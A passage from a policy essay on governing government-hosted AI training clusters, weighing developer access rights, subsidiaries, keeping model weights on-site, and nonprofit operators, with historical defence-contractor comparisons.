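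The developer would have more to lose at a hosted cluster than Anthropic did in this dispute. The Pentagon could remove Claude from its own systems, but it had no control over the computers Anthropic trained its models on. An agency that ran the gates and network of a hosted cluster could keep a developer from reaching its main model. The agreement should therefore separate the government's use of a model from the developer's right to use the site. If the two sides could not agree on permitted uses, the government could stop buying the model, but the developer should be able to continue its work or leave with its weights.

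A contract may not be enough to guarantee this, because if the appeals court's ruling stands, an agency might be able to exclude a company on national security grounds despite the contract. In the law authorizing the cluster, Congress could limit that power there and require officials to show an independent judge evidence of a security problem before removing a developer. For urgent threats, it could let officials cut the network connection first and go to the judge afterwards.

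### A separate subsidiary

A developer could try to avoid a conflict of interest by setting up a separate company to run the cluster, as the Department of Energy requires of most operators.

The subsidiary did not reassure Ramo-Wooldridge's rivals, however, because the same shareholders still stood to benefit. An AI subsidiary would also have to keep its staff from taking what they learned back to the parent. Strict rules on job changes could help, but they would make the jobs less attractive and cut the subsidiary off from the parent's newest methods, which are the main reason to hire a developer.

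A subsidiary makes most sense for work that the parent doesn't sell, such as training a model to attack power plants. Even then, the developer should not help the government evaluate its competitors.

### Models that stay inside

A developer could also agree not to sell the models it trains at the site. It could use them for its own research and sell weaker models that it trained elsewhere. The weights would then never have to leave, and the site would not need a fast connection to customers.

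The developer would still want to take the model's outputs out of the facility. If it used them to train a smaller model for sale, some of the original model's abilities would end up in ordinary data centers. The government would have to decide how much of this to allow. A complete ban would leave the developer with little return on a very expensive training run.

A developer would find a temporary restriction easier to accept. IFP estimates that Chinese models lag by eight months, so a developer might keep a model inside the site for most of a year and release it once others had nearly caught up. The site would protect the model while it was most valuable to a thief. But competitors could release equally good models sooner, and the developer would then press to move its model out early. A temporary restriction also fails for a model that can do AI research on its own, because such a model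 could stay dangerous much longer.

### A nonprofit operator

A nonprofit operator would have no shareholders and no commercial model to promote. Eberhardt Rechtin, then president of Aerospace, told the Los Angeles Times that his company also did not contract out the construction of spacecraft and could not try to influence legislation. Rival developers would probably trust such an organization with their weights more than they would trust each other.

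Nonprofit status does not always last. In 1996, Aerospace planned to become a for-profit company through a merger. Its head, Pete Aldridge, said five years of declining support from the government and Congress had hurt morale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Corp. Plans For-Profit Conversion*. The Air Force worried that it would lose its main source of space engineering expertise, pay more and face new conflicts of interest. Aerospace is still a nonprofit, but OpenAI, which also began as one, now runs its business through a for-profit company. A cluster's contract should let the government replace a nonprofit operator that wants to convert, and the government would have to fund the operator steadily enough to give it little reason to do so.

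Skill is the larger problem. A nonprofit such as Battelle could run a weight refuge or the security of a hosted cluster with much the same kinds of staff it employs now. To train a frontier model for the government, it would also need experienced people from a developer, who could work on loan while the nonprofit trained its own team, much as DuPont's staff helped the University of Chicago run the plutonium plant in Tennessee.
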